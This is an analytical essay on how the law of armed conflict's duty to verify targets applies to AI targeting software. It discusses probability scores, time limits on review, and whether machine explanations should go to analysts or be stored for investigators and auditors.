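Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United Kingdom and most other NATO members are parties to the protocol. The United States is not a party, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets. "Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances, considering both military and humanitarian needs. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for a UN war crimes prosecutor called the obligation "high but not absolute".

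The law sets no probability above which an attack is permitted, so no score automatically makes an attack lawful. The protocol also requires that a person be treated as a civilian in case of doubt, and Britain interprets "doubt" as substantial doubt that remains after an assessment. Even if a program's scores are calibrated, 40 of every 100 people it rates 60 percent likely to be militants are civilians. An analyst who knows nothing more about one of these people would find it hard to deny that the doubt is substantial.

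Scores and explanations can still affect what the law expects of a reviewer. If the reviewer can open last week's image of the site with one click, there is little excuse for not checking it. If no satellite has passed over for a month, proceeding without a recent image may be lawful. So when a display makes a check quick, the law arguably requires the reviewer to do it. A reasonable commander would also be expected to act on the warning given by a low score. Reading the software's reasons for its label adds little verification, because they come from the same source as the label.

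It is harder to judge whether the limit of 72 seconds per decision is forced by circumstances or chosen. If a launcher is about to fire, a quick look may be all that is feasible. If a headquarters has set itself a target of a thousand decisions an hour, it could have slowed down, so the time limit is a much weaker excuse. In the Minab case, a check against recent imagery was probably feasible if anyone had asked for one.

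### Explanations for investigators and explanations for analysts

The best argument for requiring explanations is accountability. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". If so, anyone investigating a bad strike has to be able to find out what the software showed the operator and commanders, and what that output was based on. After the al-Baghdadi raid, for example, a record of the software's exact output would show whether it had reported only a vehicle or also marked the vehicle as hostile.

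Auditing is another reason. Developers need stored inputs and outputs from many nominations to find faults such as a classifier's reliance on the background.

Both arguments support keeping records, which is different from showing explanations to analysts. Investigators and auditors need faithful explanations because they want to know what produced the nomination. Analysts mainly need explanations they can verify. Reasons that a second model writes afterwards, as in the dermatology experiment, can be neither faithful nor verifiable, yet a force could present them as proof that its system is "explainable". The policies use that word, or "understandable", without separating the needs of investigators and auditors from those of analysts.

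Critics can therefore argue that requiring explanations reassures commanders and legislators without helping anyone reject errors. The experiments partly support them. Wrong diagnoses did the most harm when they came with written reasons, and half of the sonar operators found heat maps somewhat useful even though the maps did not measurably help them. Explanations can also shift blame to the analyst, who will look careless for having read three plausible reasons and pressed "accept", even if those reasons made the error harder to notice.

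A force could answer much of this criticism by storing explanations for investigators and showing analysts only the kinds that have helped in tests with users. But an analyst sometimes knows of something, such as the sawmill near the junction, that would expose a bad reason, and can't use that knowledge if the reason is hidden. Commanders may also object to approving strikes on grounds they are not allowed to see. As a compromise, analysts could open the explanation after recording a first judgement, which would also give investigators a record of whether the explanation changed the analyst's mind.

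The Pentagon could also base the "concrete, testable requirements" that its directive already calls for on what reviewers do. For instance, it could require that trained analysts, working at operational speed on images that include decoys, reject at least 60 percent of wrong nominations and accept at least 90 percent of right ones. Commanders and governments would have to set the exact figures. It would be easier to show that a display fails this requirement than to show that it isn't "appropriately understandable", since almost any display can pass for that.
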